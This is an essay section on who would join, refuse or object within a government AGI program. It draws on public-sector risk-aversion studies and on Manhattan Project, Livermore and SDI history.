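Government jobs are usually secure, so people who dislike risk should find them attractive, and in most studies they do. In *Public Sector Employees*, Buurman, Delfgaauw and colleagues (2012) analyzed a Dutch survey from 2000 that let respondents choose a gift certificate, a lottery ticket or a donation to charity as their reward, each worth 25 guilders (about 11 euros). Among the 2,662 employees in the sample, public employees were about 7 percentage points less likely to choose the lottery ticket than comparable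 private employees.

In *Risk aversion and public sector employment*, Chang studied larger stakes by tracking what 6,276 South Korean employees owned between 2000 and 2017. Those who began their careers in the public sector held about 68% of their wealth in safer assets, compared with 63% for those who began in the private sector, and the gap stayed roughly constant as they gained experience. "Safer assets" here means real estate, whose price index varied much less than the stock market. This is a rather indirect measure of caution, because a new civil servant might own more property if her parents helped her buy it, which Chang acknowledged she couldn't account for, or if a bank lent to her more readily because her job was secure.

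In Germany, *Risk Aversion and Sorting into Public Sector Employment* (Pfeifer, 2011) also found that risk-averse people sort into public sector jobs, using a national panel survey and questionnaires given to students. Attitudes to career risk and unemployment mattered more than attitudes to risk in general. *Risk Aversion and the Teaching Profession* (Ayaita and Stürmer, 2019), which used a sample of 18,381 people, found that German teachers disliked risk more than even other civil servants did, especially career risk.

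In *Individual Risk Aversion and Public Sector Socialization*, Lee, Wang and Tai (2026) followed the same Germans from 2008 to 2018 to test whether government work also makes people more cautious after they join. After controlling for total work experience, they found that time in the public sector had no effect of its own. Long-serving public employees showed signs of a small, gradual increase in caution, but further analyses of how individuals changed showed that their attitudes stayed stable. Together with the constant gap in Korea, this makes sorting the better explanation for the difference between the sectors.

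All these studies measured people's attitudes to risking their own money or job, and none measured whether someone would delay a product that might hurt strangers. The two attitudes could easily differ in the same person. Chang cited earlier research in which willingness to take risks varied seven times as much between situations for the same person as it did between people.

For an AGI program the difference matters a great deal, because caution about a career can work against caution about the technology. Suppose a model has failed a safety test and the director still wants to start the next training run on Monday. Four engineers might respond like this:

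| | Worried about the model | Not worried about the model |
|---|---|---|
| Protects her career | Mentions the problem once, then signs | Signs |
| Accepts risk to her career | Refuses to sign and may resign | Signs, or argues for starting on Friday |

People who joined the program for a secure job might score as cautious on a personality questionnaire and still start the run if refusing was more dangerous to their careers. If the program punished staff for approving something that later went wrong, the same people would have a selfish reason to ask for more tests. People who identify strongly with their organization tend to be more willing to report wrongdoing, but Chang cited evidence that this link is weaker among the risk averse.

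A state AGI program might not attract people who dislike career risk. A permanent civil service post would suit them, especially if they had few good job options elsewhere, but a two-year appointment under a president whose successor might close the program would not. A researcher who gave up unvested shares to take such an appointment would be accepting more career risk than one who stayed at her company.

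Generosity seems less stable than attitudes to risk. In the Dutch survey, people who had recently started in the public sector were more likely than private employees to give their reward to charity. The difference disappeared among those with several years' service and reversed among those with even longer service. Private employees showed no such pattern. Because the survey was done only once, some of this could reflect who stayed in the public sector rather than changes in individuals, though the pattern remained after Buurman and colleagues accounted for age.

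One explanation, supported by some evidence, is that public employees thought they already gave enough at work. In the public sector, 55% considered their salary insufficient, compared with 42% in the private sector. Feeling underpaid lowered the chance of donating by 14.6 percentage points among public employees, but by only 5.5 points among private ones. A safety idealist who had accepted a large pay cut might come to feel the same way after a few years and decide she no longer had to stay late to recheck someone else's test results.

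### Police applicants and soldiers

A secret program with armed guards and security vetting would resemble a police force or an army more than a school. Studies of people who join the police or the army are relevant mostly to patriots, and perhaps to hawks.

Friebel, Kosfeld and Thielmann (2019) had applicants to the German police and people who hadn't applied play games for money. In a trust game, one player sends money to another, the experimenters increase the amount, and the second player decides how much to send back. The police applicants were more trustworthy, sending back larger shares than the others did. In another game, a third person could spend her own money to reward or punish the players. The applicants spent more on this, showing that they were also more willing to make others cooperate.

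In an AGI program, a readiness to enforce cooperation could help or hurt. It might lead an engineer to report a colleague who skipped a test. But if the staff thought cooperating meant meeting the director's deadline, the same engineer might turn on a colleague who asked for a delay. Reputation probably matters too. According to a summary from the American Economic Association, results might differ in countries such as Mexico or Greece, where reports of police corruption are more common.

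Evidence on soldiers comes from Germany when it still had conscription. Military service was the default, but men with a conscientious objection could do civilian service instead if they went through a complicated procedure. Jackson, Thoemmes and colleagues (2012), in *Military Training and Personality Trait Development*, tested young men's personalities before they made this choice and several times afterward. Those who went into the military had scored lower beforehand on agreeableness (roughly, warmth and consideration for others), neuroticism and openness to new experience.

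The gap in agreeableness was 0.29 standard deviations, so a randomly chosen future soldier would be less agreeable than a randomly chosen future civilian worker about 58% of the time. The other two gaps were about half as large.

To separate the effect of service from the effect of choosing it, Jackson and colleagues matched 241 soldiers with 628 civilians who had similar personalities at the start. According to *Be all you can be* (Fradera, 2012), both groups became less neurotic, more conscientious and more agreeable, as young adults generally do. The changes differed only in agreeableness, which rose by 0.21 standard deviations among the soldiers and 0.32 among the civilians. The soldiers were still less agreeable than the civilians five years after training, when many were at university or in civilian jobs.

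The effect of service may not be real, however. Schult and Sparfeldt (2015), in *Compulsory Military Service and Personality Development*, looked for the same pattern in a more representative German sample, which included men without the school record needed for university. Before service, the future soldiers were again less agreeable, by 0.33 standard deviations. But neither group's agreeableness changed significantly during service, and the earlier gaps in neuroticism and openness didn't reappear. The study had only 129 men, so it could easily have missed a small effect. Even the initial gap in agreeableness was small enough that one at least as large would appear by chance about one time in fifteen if the groups didn't really differ.

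These studies may reveal as much about the objectors as about the soldiers, because the objectors had to do something unusual. American soldiers, by contrast, are volunteers, and Time reported the researchers' warning that selection might work differently in countries without conscription.

Less agreeable recruits would not necessarily make a program more reckless. A disagreeable engineer might care less about harm to strangers, but she might also find it easier to tell a general that he is wrong. Agreeable people can be very reluctant to voice disagreement in a meeting.

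### Freedom to publish

The economist Scott Stern studied people much more like AI researchers. For *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), he surveyed biologists with doctorates who had received more than one job offer and asked how the offers differed in salary and in the freedom to do and publish science.

Stern compared offers made to the same scientist because comparing across scientists would mislead. The best scientists tend to get both higher salaries and more freedom, which can hide the salary each gives up for that freedom. Once he removed these differences in ability, employers that let scientists publish offered salaries roughly a fifth to a quarter lower.

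This matters to safety idealists and anyone else who wants a scientific reputation. If a researcher who earns $1 million valued publishing as highly as Stern's biologists did, a publishing ban would feel like losing at least $200,000 a year, twice the loss assumed for the invented pool. At state pay of $700,000, the ban would then cut the program's staff from 342 to about 186 and raise the hawks' share from 22% to 27%.

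That is probably too high for people who already work at frontier laboratories, because these companies keep much of their most valuable research secret. A researcher who cares intensely about publishing may already have left for a university. A state program would take away the freedoms that remain, such as being able to publish safety research, speak at conferences, or tell a future employer what she has been doing for three years.

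### When the president changes

Political disagreement can affect staff long after they are recruited. In *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations* (2023), Spenkuch, Teso and Xu matched US federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registrations. When the presidency changed parties, the new president's supporters replaced the outgoing political appointees. Career civil servants showed no such cycle, and at any time a sizable share of them belonged to the party that had lost the last presidential election.

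The researchers then looked at officers who manage government contracts. They compared the same officer's work under presidents of both parties, so that differences in skill between officers wouldn't affect the result. Cost overruns were about 8% larger when the officer and the president belonged to opposing parties, which the researchers attributed to lower morale. The result resembles the slump that Besley and Ghatak predicted after an election.

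The finding is mildly worrying for a program that relied on patriots, because people who think of themselves as serving the country still seem to work a little less well for a president they oppose. It also complicates measuring dissent by counting resignations, since the civil servants stayed and their disagreement showed only in the budgets.

The result may not fully apply to a state AGI program. Party registration poorly predicts someone's views on AI risk, and a researcher can find another job much more easily than most contract officers. Senior posts in the program might also go to political appointees, whose turnover followed elections.

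### From nurses and clerks to a few hundred researchers

The Zambian trial has the strongest design of these studies, but its participants are perhaps the least similar to likely recruits for a government AGI program. Only 4.4% of the local population had the schooling needed to apply, and just over half of that group had been out of work or in unpaid work during the previous year. Nearly all the applicants would count as having weak outside options by the standards of a frontier laboratory. The trial's logic is that the most able recruits have to care most about the job because they give up the most to take it. That should apply even more strongly to researchers with offers of $1 million or more, except those already so rich that the money hardly matters to them.

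Most of these studies also began with people who had applied for a job or said they would like one. A state AGI program would probably contact senior researchers directly, as companies do, so whoever chose them would screen the candidates before they could decide whether to apply. If a director called only former colleagues, their views could determine the program's culture regardless of the pay or the mission statement.

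Small differences in averages also matter less in a small staff. Among 300 people, the Dutch gap of 7 percentage points amounts to 21 people, and more than that might follow one admired scientist into or out of the program.

None of these studies included a group that closely resembles security hawks. Soldiers and police officers accept danger to themselves, and some may see the world as hawks do, but nobody asked them whether they would accept a greater chance of a catastrophe to stay ahead of a rival. The researchers measured personality, honesty, generosity and attitudes to money, but not whether people believed their employer's product might be dangerous, which is the main thing AI researchers disagree about.

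A government could test some of this by sending some researchers a recruitment letter about national competition and others a letter about safety. But there may be too few researchers for a clear answer. Suppose it sent each letter to 300 people, and 30 replied to the competition letter while 45 replied to the safety letter. A gap at least that large would appear about one time in sixteen even if the two letters worked equally well.

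## The Manhattan Project: who joined, who refused and who objected

The Manhattan Project, the secret US government program that built the first atomic bombs, recruited many of the world's best physicists, and some of them later explained why they joined, stayed or objected. The US Army took over the work in 1942 under General Leslie Groves. Scientists at the Metallurgical Laboratory in Chicago designed the reactors that made plutonium, and huge plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State produced the material for the bombs. The physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer ran the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, that designed the bombs.

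*We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) puts the project's peak workforce at around 125,000 people in June 1944, nearly one in every thousand Americans, and notes that the vast majority didn't know what the work was for. Their decisions to join therefore can't show what kind of people the project's purpose attracted or put off.

### Recruitment in wartime

Even scientists sometimes agreed to join before they knew what the work was. Philip Wallace was teaching mathematics at MIT in December 1942 when his former department head wrote that an important wartime project in Montreal needed him. The letter didn't say what the project was, but Wallace was a patriot and agreed anyway. He recalled in *Atomic Energy in Canada* that people already understood he would say yes when something like this came up. Secrecy could also override a person's wishes. The physicist Joseph Rotblat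 (1985) recalled in *Leaving the bomb project* that a Quaker who had refused war work ended up doing bomb research because nobody explained what it was.

Scientists who did know joined mainly because they feared Germany would build the bomb first. The pool of recruits was broad partly because practically every physicist in America wanted to beat Germany, refugees from Europe most of all. Private employers also offered little competition. Universities had employed most physicists before the war, and by 1942 many of their departments had turned to military research, so the usual alternative to working on the bomb was working at another war laboratory. The project generally paid academic scientists about what their universities had paid them.

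In the invented pool of 1,000 AI researchers, about 640 would join if the state paid $1 million, which is what most of them already earn. Hawks would make up 15% of the staff, about half their share if the state paid $200,000. A government can hire a fairly representative group of experts if they have no better-paid alternative, a condition that required no extra spending in 1942.

Vetting narrowed the pool less than one might expect. *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (Wellerstein, 2012) reproduces a letter that Groves sent after the war to David Lilienthal, head of the new civilian Atomic Energy Commission. Groves admitted that he had cleared some people despite "considerable doubt as to their character, associations, and absolute loyalty", usually because the project couldn't do without their knowledge. With the war over, he saw no reason to keep them. According to *Thoughts on Making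 the Bomb* (Lamperti, 2012), security officers did exclude some people during the war, including four of Oppenheimer's students.

The project was also flexible about citizenship. In the Nuclear Museum's *Joseph Rotblat's Interview*, Rotblat recalled that the Americans wanted only British subjects on the British team, so Britain quickly naturalized several refugees. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, was a Soviet spy. Rotblat refused to give up his Polish citizenship, and Groves made an exception for him. A peacetime AGI program would have less justification for exceptions and would probably begin with rules closer to those Groves recommended in 1946.

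### Three people who said no

Franco Rasetti had worked with Enrico Fermi in Rome on the neutron experiments that helped make the bomb possible. In September 1942, when he was a professor in Quebec, he was invited to join the secret work in Montreal. The offer included ideal working conditions, a prominent position and a very attractive salary, according to uniaktuell's *A nuclear explosion in the soul*. He refused, although he was officially an enemy alien, as an Italian in wartime Canada, and had reason to want the authorities' goodwill.

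After Hiroshima he told his colleagues that physics had sold its soul to the devil, and he turned more and more to fossils, which he said at least carried no risk of killing anyone (Université Laval, 2000). He said this in 1945, so it may not be exactly what he thought three years earlier.

Fermi joined the project and became one of its leaders. Yet in the Caltech Archives' *Franco Rasetti Oral History Interview*, Rasetti said that he and Fermi had held exactly the same political position and that neither liked discussing politics. He was talking about politics in general, not the bomb. Still, a recruiter who asked both men about their political views might have expected them to make the same decision about joining.

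Lise Meitner, who had helped explain nuclear fission, refused to join, saying "I will have nothing to do with a bomb!" Peace Magazine's *In Praise of Those Who Would Not Build the Bomb* quotes her biographer Ruth Lewin Sime, who attributed the refusal to deep revulsion. The National Park Service's *Women of the Manhattan Project* dates the invitation to 1942, while Today in Science History's *Lise Meitner Quotes* dates it to 1943 and says it was to join British scientists at Los Alamos. The later date is more plausible because Los Alamos didn't open until 1943. Meitner had fled Berlin in 1938 and had more reason than most to fear a German bomb, so even scientists with good reason to fear the enemy did not all join.

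Isidor Rabi turned down Oppenheimer's offer to make him associate director at Los Alamos, but he visited as a consultant. He was already helping to run the radar laboratory at MIT and thought the Allies could lose the war without enough radar. Robert Bacher, who did move to Los Alamos, had earlier said that many of the radar staff thought it crazy to send people to "this fool's project". Rabi's wife also didn't want to go, and they thought the move would be bad for their children. And he had disliked bombing since he saw pictures of a Japanese raid near Shanghai in 1933. But as Lamperti pointed out, Rabi minded the bombing of Germans less and later accepted Hiroshima as a way to end the war quickly.

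Rabi refused mainly because he had another way to help win the war. A state AGI program might similarly lose patriots to other government work, such as cyber defense, even if they didn't object to the program.

### Rotblat's departure

Rotblat came to Los Alamos in early 1944 with the British team. He had struggled over whether to work on the bomb and decided it was justified only to deter Hitler from using one. In March, Groves said over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat, in *Rotblat Account*, called this "a disagreeable shock". Conversations with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr made him worry about an arms race. But he stayed until late in the year, and asked to leave after James Chadwick, who led the British team, told him of intelligence that the Germans weren't working on a bomb.

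Security officers produced a thick file accusing him of planning to parachute into Poland with atomic secrets for the Soviets. He refuted it easily because it included dates that could be checked. The head of security accepted this but ordered him not to tell anyone why he was leaving. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife, who was still in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

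Rotblat wondered why other scientists didn't leave too. The most common reason he heard was curiosity about whether the calculations were right, and these people thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some expected the bomb to save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought all these scientists were a minority and that most weren't troubled by moral questions. He published this about forty years later, and as the one who had left, he may have judged his colleagues harshly.

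Because he had been ordered to keep quiet, his departure had no influence on anyone. Robert Wilson, who headed the experimental physics division, didn't know about it when he later wrote that at least one of the hundreds of scientists might have been expected to leave. Hirschman's theory assumes that managers notice when people leave and can find out why. At Los Alamos the managers knew, but the other scientists were kept from finding out.

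Rotblat's departure is the only known resignation from wartime Los Alamos on moral grounds, but it may also have been partly a dismissal. Wellerstein reports that Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, argued that Chadwick had his own reasons for wanting Rotblat gone. French scientists on the project hoped to return to Paris and see their old boss, a known Communist, which alarmed Groves. Chadwick could placate Groves by removing everyone on his team who wasn't British. In *The physicist who fought war and cancer*, Brown (2025) called the circumstances "far more complicated" than Rotblat's own account, though "no less noble". Rotblat had warned readers that his account left out personal matters of some importance.

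### Three documents from Chicago

In Chicago the scientists objected as a group. Many on the project had begun to fear a nuclear arms race as the danger from Germany faded (Byers 2002). On June 1, 1945, the Interim Committee, which advised the secretary of war on atomic policy, concluded that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning. Arthur Compton, who oversaw the Chicago laboratory, reported this to his staff. A group led by James Franck, a Nobel laureate and refugee from Germany, then formed its own committee, according to the Nuclear Museum. Franck had joined the project in 1942 on the condition that he could give his views on using the bomb to someone at the highest level if America was the first to get near one.

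The committee finished on June 11. *The "Franck Report"* (1945) argued that secrecy couldn't protect the United States for long, because scientists elsewhere already knew the basic physics and other nations might catch up in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, four years later.) It also argued that only an international agreement could prevent an arms race, and that other countries would hardly trust a nation that had built such a weapon in secret and dropped it without warning. The committee therefore proposed demonstrating the bomb in a desert or on a barren island before representatives of the United Nations. It added that even someone who thought an agreement was hopeless should hesitate to use the bomb early, since that would start the race sooner.

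Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, so he left it with Stimson's office. Stimson may never have read it. The question of a demonstration then went to a panel of four scientists, Oppenheimer, Fermi, Compton and Ernest Lawrence, who answered on June 16 that "we see no acceptable alternative to direct military use" (reproduced by JF Ptak Science Books, 2008).

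In July, Compton asked Farrington Daniels, the laboratory's director, to poll the scientists. Daniels (1945), in *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, reported 150 votes on five options:

| Option | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Use the bomb in the way that is militarily most effective | 23 | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 69 | 46% |
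| Give a demonstration in America with Japanese representatives present, then a chance to surrender before full use | 39 | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 16 | 11% |
| Keep it as secret as possible and don't use it in this war | 3 | 2% |

The most popular option, a "military demonstration in Japan", was ambiguous. It could mean bombing a nearly empty target or a naval base with a town around it. If the 69 people who chose it were willing to see a real attack, 61% of the voters accepted one without a harmless demonstration first. If they weren't, 85% wanted something milder than immediate full use. An official could have cited the poll to support either position.

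The sample had problems too, because Daniels asked section chiefs to show the questions to some of their staff. About 250 scientists worked under him, according to JF Ptak Science Books. He dated the vote to Thursday, July 18, but that day was a Wednesday. If the vote was on July 12 instead, nobody had yet seen an atomic bomb explode, because the first test was on July 16. Compton sent the results to the Army with the third document, a petition organized by the physicist Leo Szilard.

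Szilard had helped start the American program in 1939 by getting Albert Einstein to write to President Roosevelt. According to the Nuclear Museum, in the spring of 1945 he gave James Byrnes, the next secretary of state, a memorandum against using the bomb, but Byrnes refused to pass it on to President Truman. Szilard then drafted a petition. The first version, dated July 3, described the bomb as a way to wipe out whole cities without mercy and urged Truman not to use it in that phase of the war.

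On July 4, Szilard sent copies of his petition to colleagues at Oak Ridge and Los Alamos. In his cover letter (Szilard 1945, *Szilard Petition, cover letter, July 4, 1945*), he reminded them that people condemned Germans for not protesting against Nazi crimes, and said that the project's scientists would have less excuse for silence. The same day, Groves wrote to ask Winston Churchill's science adviser how to combat Szilard and his colleagues, according to *The Man Who Tried To Halt the Atomic Bombings*.

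Colleagues criticized the draft, and Szilard weakened it. The final version of July 17, *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945), allowed for use of the bomb if the United States had published its surrender terms and Japan had refused them. Even then, the signers asked Truman to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilard and 69 others signed it, although another copy gives the total as 68.

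The signers' job titles show that the objection had spread across fields and ranks. At least 12 of the 70 worked in biology or health, and 20 were research assistants or had "junior" in their titles. Two were soldiers in the Army's Special Engineer Detachment, petitioning their commander-in-chief. The signers also included Eugene Wigner, who later won a Nobel Prize, and the director of the biology division. Later official lists marked each signer as "Important" or "Not Important" and often gave the date they left the project. Gene Dannen, who published the names, thought it reasonable to conclude that officials had used these lists to retaliate.

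Szilard sent the petition through official channels, via Compton and then the Army. It reached Stimson's office on August 1, a week after the order to use the bomb went out, and Stimson's aides filed it. Truman almost certainly never saw it. Wellerstein wrote that fewer than a dozen people had a say in wartime atomic policy and that those in power never took the Chicago scientists' proposals seriously.

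None of the three documents asked the project to stop building the bomb. They objected to how the government might use it. Their authors had willingly helped to make it, and many had joined for a hawk's reason, to stay ahead of Germany. That reason no longer applied once Germany had lost, but Groves already saw the Soviets as a rival to beat.

### Why Los Alamos was quieter

Los Alamos produced no comparable report or petition, but Wilson organized a meeting there on "The impact of the gadget on civilization". Oppenheimer attended most such meetings and argued that work should continue even after Germany's defeat, because the world had to see the bomb to understand the danger. Wilson preferred a demonstration in an uninhabited place, but he kept working, and Lamperti quotes him as recalling that "Nobody slowed up a bit after VE day."

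Self-selection might explain part of the difference. People willing to move to a closed site in the New Mexico desert were perhaps more committed than those who worked in Chicago and went home every evening. Szilard reportedly said that nobody could think straight in a place like Los Alamos, and the petition may have begun in Chicago because he preferred to live there. But fear of Germany had brought people to both laboratories, some scientists, including Fermi, moved from one to the other, and nobody surveyed the scientists' motives at the time.

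Workload seems a better explanation. Chicago had finished most of its main task once the Hanford reactors were running in late 1944, and its staff had time to think about what came next. Los Alamos was racing to finish the bomb until mid-July 1945. Richard Feynman, who worked there, later said that in the rush he forgot to think about why he had joined.

The effect of isolation is harder to judge. Oak Ridge was also a closed site, and some of its scientists signed petitions of their own. But its research laboratory had close ties to Chicago and employed many people from there, so they may have picked up the argument from former colleagues.

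Oppenheimer's influence also mattered, although the main witness to it was hostile to him. In *Petition Request from Szilard to Edward Teller*, Szilard (1945) asked Teller, a physicist, to circulate the petition at Los Alamos and described it as based on "purely moral considerations". Teller later said that Oppenheimer talked him out of it by arguing that scientists shouldn't use their prestige to influence political decisions. By then, Teller had testified against Oppenheimer at a security hearing, and the two were no longer friends. In his 1945 reply to Szilard, Teller gave a different reason. He thought that using the bomb in combat might be the best way to convince people that another war would be fatal.

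Compton's behavior suggests that a director can make a large difference. He and Oppenheimer had both signed the advice in favor of military use. But Compton also arranged a poll of his staff and forwarded a petition he disagreed with, so scientists in Chicago who wanted to object had a boss who would pass their objections on.

The best evidence against sorting is that largely the same Los Alamos scientists who sent nothing to Washington in July 1945 had begun to organize by the end of August. They formed an association to campaign for international control of atomic energy, and several hundred joined. The staff hadn't changed enough to explain the shift. The deadline had passed, the secret was out and they had read about Hiroshima, but it's hard to say which of these changes mattered most.

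### The question of igniting the atmosphere

The project also had to decide whether to run a small risk of destroying the world. In the summer of 1942, Oppenheimer gathered a few theorists in Berkeley, and Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the air. The explosion could make nitrogen nuclei fuse, which would release more heat and cause more fusion nearby. The reaction could spread only if fusion heated the air faster than the air lost energy through radiation. Hans Bethe calculated that the air would cool too fast for this to happen.

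Compton later wrote that it would have been better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. The novelist Pearl Buck reported in 1959, after interviewing him, that he had been willing to go ahead if the chance of that was below about three in a million. About 2.3 billion people were alive then, so a risk of three in a million amounts to roughly 7,000 expected deaths, not counting future generations. Bethe rejected the story and said the calculations had shown that ignition was impossible, so there was no probability to set a limit on.

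Teller and two colleagues set out the physics of atmospheric ignition in a report dated August 1946, a year after the bombings. They found that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it, even under assumptions that favored ignition, but still recommended further work. Fermi had annoyed Groves on the eve of the first test by jokingly taking bets on whether the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

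There's no good evidence that anyone's view of this risk depended on why they had joined. Teller and Bethe had both left Germany after the Nazis took power and had similar reasons to hurry. Teller raised the alarm even though he was unusually eager to build bigger weapons, and he later pushed for the hydrogen bomb. But this is a weak test of whether hawks accept more danger, because few people worked on the question and the physics was fairly clear. Most of the staff couldn't disagree because they hadn't heard of the problem.

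### What is different about AI

In 2024 a US congressional commission called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and the energy secretary later described the AI race as "Manhattan Project 2". In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) criticized several analogies between AI and nuclear weapons. In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear launch, while the heads of private companies decide when to release AI models. The harm from a model may also come after its release, when people misuse it. She cited two experts who argued that nuclear weapons have no counterpart to the public release of a powerful, general-purpose tool.

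This affects how staff could object. The Chicago scientists knew which decision they wanted to change and who would make it, even if they couldn't reach him. In an AGI program, the dangerous decisions might include starting a training run, giving a model access to other computers, or letting another agency copy it. An engineer might object to ten such decisions in a year and have trouble saying which one justified a petition, though she would also have more than one chance to be heard.

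An opinion piece in Common Dreams argued that people exaggerate some differences between the nuclear and AI arms races, including the role of private profit in AI. It also said the Manhattan Project showed that scientists have considerable influence. That claim is easier to defend for 1939, when Szilard helped persuade the government to begin, than for 1945, when he tried to restrain it.

The job market differs more clearly, because a government would now have to compete with companies that have made many of their researchers rich, and it would have no world war to help it recruit. A researcher who turned down a state AGI program could also go on building AGI at a company, perhaps for more money, whereas Rasetti gave up neutron research altogether.

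## Livermore: recruits, boycotters and the X-ray laser dispute

After the Second World War, an American physicist could turn down weapons work and still have a good university career. This makes the weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, a better test of sorting than wartime Los Alamos. Livermore opened in 1952 because some physicists and officials wanted hydrogen bombs sooner than Los Alamos seemed likely to deliver them. In the 1980s, Livermore worked on a missile defense program that thousands of academic scientists publicly refused to join.

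### The advice against a crash program

After the Soviet atomic test of August 1949, Edward Teller wanted the United States to answer with a hydrogen bomb. In this weapon, then called the "Super", an atomic bomb ignites fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. The General Advisory Committee (1949), which advised the Atomic Energy Commission on scientific questions, met that October to consider an all-out effort to build it. Oppenheimer chaired the committee, and none of the eight members present supported such an effort.

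The General Advisory Committee thought the hydrogen bomb would probably work, and gave a determined effort a better than even chance of producing one within five years. Its members worried mainly about the bomb's power. Deuterium is cheap and more of it makes a bigger explosion, so the only limit on the bomb's size was what an aircraft or ship could carry. The version they considered would release 100 to 1,000 times as much energy as an atomic bomb. Six members, including Oppenheimer, warned that it might become "a weapon of genocide" and wanted the United States to give it up unconditionally. They argued that American work on the bomb wouldn't deter the Soviets from building one, and that the United States already had enough atomic bombs to retaliate if the Soviets used theirs.

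The other two members, Fermi and Rabi, called the Super "an evil thing considered in any light". They wanted to invite other countries to renounce it too, and thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspections. None of the eight opposed nuclear weapons in general, and their joint report urged more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield.

The members' wartime choices would have been a poor guide to these opinions. Fermi had helped lead the Manhattan Project and Rabi had turned down a senior job in it, yet they signed the same statement in 1949. Fermi and Oppenheimer had advised in 1945 that there was no acceptable alternative to using the atomic bomb on Japan.

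President Truman overruled the committee in January 1950. Teller said the committee's moralizing tone "shocked" him and only strengthened his resolve, according to Shapin's *Megaton Man*.

### A young staff

Teller had trouble recruiting senior colleagues to work on the hydrogen bomb. Hans Bethe turned down his invitation in the fall of 1949, though he did some work on it at Los Alamos after the Korean War began in 1950. Los Alamos had shrunk to 1,200 employees by 1946. According to Los Alamos Science (1983), it grew to 3,000 by 1954 and brought back many of its senior wartime scientists as consultants, often for months at a time. Many senior physicists were apparently willing to help with weapons for a while without making a career of it. A state AGI program might get similar part-time help from people who would refuse a permanent post.

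Teller disagreed with the senior staff at Los Alamos about how to develop the bomb and decided the country needed a second laboratory. OSTI's *Edward Teller* describes how he won over the physicist Ernest Lawrence, the Air Force and a congressional committee, who together forced the laboratory on a reluctant Atomic Energy Commission. Physics and History's *The Second Weapons Lab* (2020) adds that Teller briefed a National Security Council subcommittee that included the commission's chairman, Gordon Dean. Dean gave in after senior Pentagon and State Department officials backed the idea.

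Lawrence chose Herbert York, a 32-year-old former student of his, as the first director. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2022) describes York and his colleagues as a remarkable group of young scientists who wanted to create a "new ideas" laboratory. Teller later recalled that the lab opened with fewer than 150 people and barely enough desks for them, according to Nuclear Engineering International.

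York, who was 32, recruited largely through his connections at Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley. His contacts there would have been young whatever older physicists thought about hydrogen bombs, so the youth of Livermore's staff doesn't show that older physicists stayed away in disapproval. Teller also became most unpopular later, after he testified against Oppenheimer in 1954. That testimony ended his relationship with much of the physics community, according to The Nation's *Learning to Love the Bomb*. Asked at the security hearing whether he was having difficulty recruiting young people to Livermore, Teller replied that he was about to spend three days at a Physical Society meeting trying to persuade more of them. One of those he approached, who went on to write the essay, was "extremely grateful" never to hear from him again.

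Four of York's first hires, Harold Brown, John Foster, Michael May and Roger Batzel, later became directors of the laboratory, and Batzel was still in charge in the 1980s. If a state AGI program hired its first hundred people from one director's circle of friends, some of them might still be running it decades later.

York, the first director of Livermore, later changed his mind. In his article *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, he judged that the committee's opposition in 1949 had been basically correct.

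### Why the first tests failed

Livermore's first nuclear test, of a device called Ruth in March 1953, was a fizzle, an explosion far smaller than its designers intended. Physics and History's *Oops, Livermore fizzles* (2020) includes a photograph of the tower that held the device, taken after the explosion. Teller, whom York had put in charge of weapons design, was determined to test a hydride bomb, whose fuel combines uranium with hydrogen. A second hydride device did no better that April, and Livermore's first hydrogen bomb test, in 1954, also fell far short.

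Los Alamos exploded the world's first full hydrogen device in the fall of 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Teller had considered Los Alamos too slow, but it succeeded before his new laboratory had tested anything.

Livermore's young recruits may have been bolder than the staff of Los Alamos, or they may just have had less experience designing bombs. But their orders to compete would have pushed even a cautious staff toward unusual designs. Suppose a government already has a design worth 10 points. A second laboratory can produce a similar design worth 9, or try something new that has a 20% chance of being worth 20 and otherwise fails. The safe design is worth more on its own, at 9 points against an average of 4. But the government will use whichever laboratory's design is better, so the safe design adds nothing, while the gamble adds 2 points on average. The second laboratory is therefore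 more useful if it gambles, even if its staff dislike risk.

Teller's authority mattered too. At Los Alamos during the war, he was fixated on the hydrogen bomb, but Oppenheimer gave priority to the atomic bomb. At Livermore, Teller could get his favorite design tested. York also gave him a veto over other people's designs, which he never used. These two explanations seem more convincing than the recruits' temperament, since Teller got different results in different jobs. But nobody at the time compared the two staffs' attitudes to risk.

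This boldness was also fairly safe, because a bomb that fizzles only costs money and embarrasses its designers. An AGI program that had to outdo private companies would have the same reason to try unusual methods, but its worst outcome might be a system that worked better than expected and that nobody knew how to control.

### The pledge against Star Wars

In 1983 President Reagan called for a shield that would make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, paid for research on lasers, sensors and software that might stop thousands of Soviet warheads in flight. Much of the research took place at weapons laboratories and companies, but SDI officials also wanted university scientists to work on it.

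In May 1985, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher at Cornell, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student there, began a campaign against taking the money, according to Physics Today. Physicists at the University of Illinois started a similar petition, and the two groups then agreed on a common text.

Thomsen (2018) reproduces the whole pledge in *The Strategic Defense Initiative*. Its signers called SDI "ill-conceived and dangerous" and promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They argued that no defense could reliably protect the American population, and that a partial one would encourage the Soviets to build more missiles. They also expected the program to restrict academic freedom, because officials admitted that successful unclassified projects might become classified.

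The signers refused even harmless research because they thought the government was using the names of respected institutions to win votes in Congress, so anyone who took the money would help make SDI politically acceptable, whatever their own views. Safety idealists who worried about lending respectability to a state AGI program could make the same argument.

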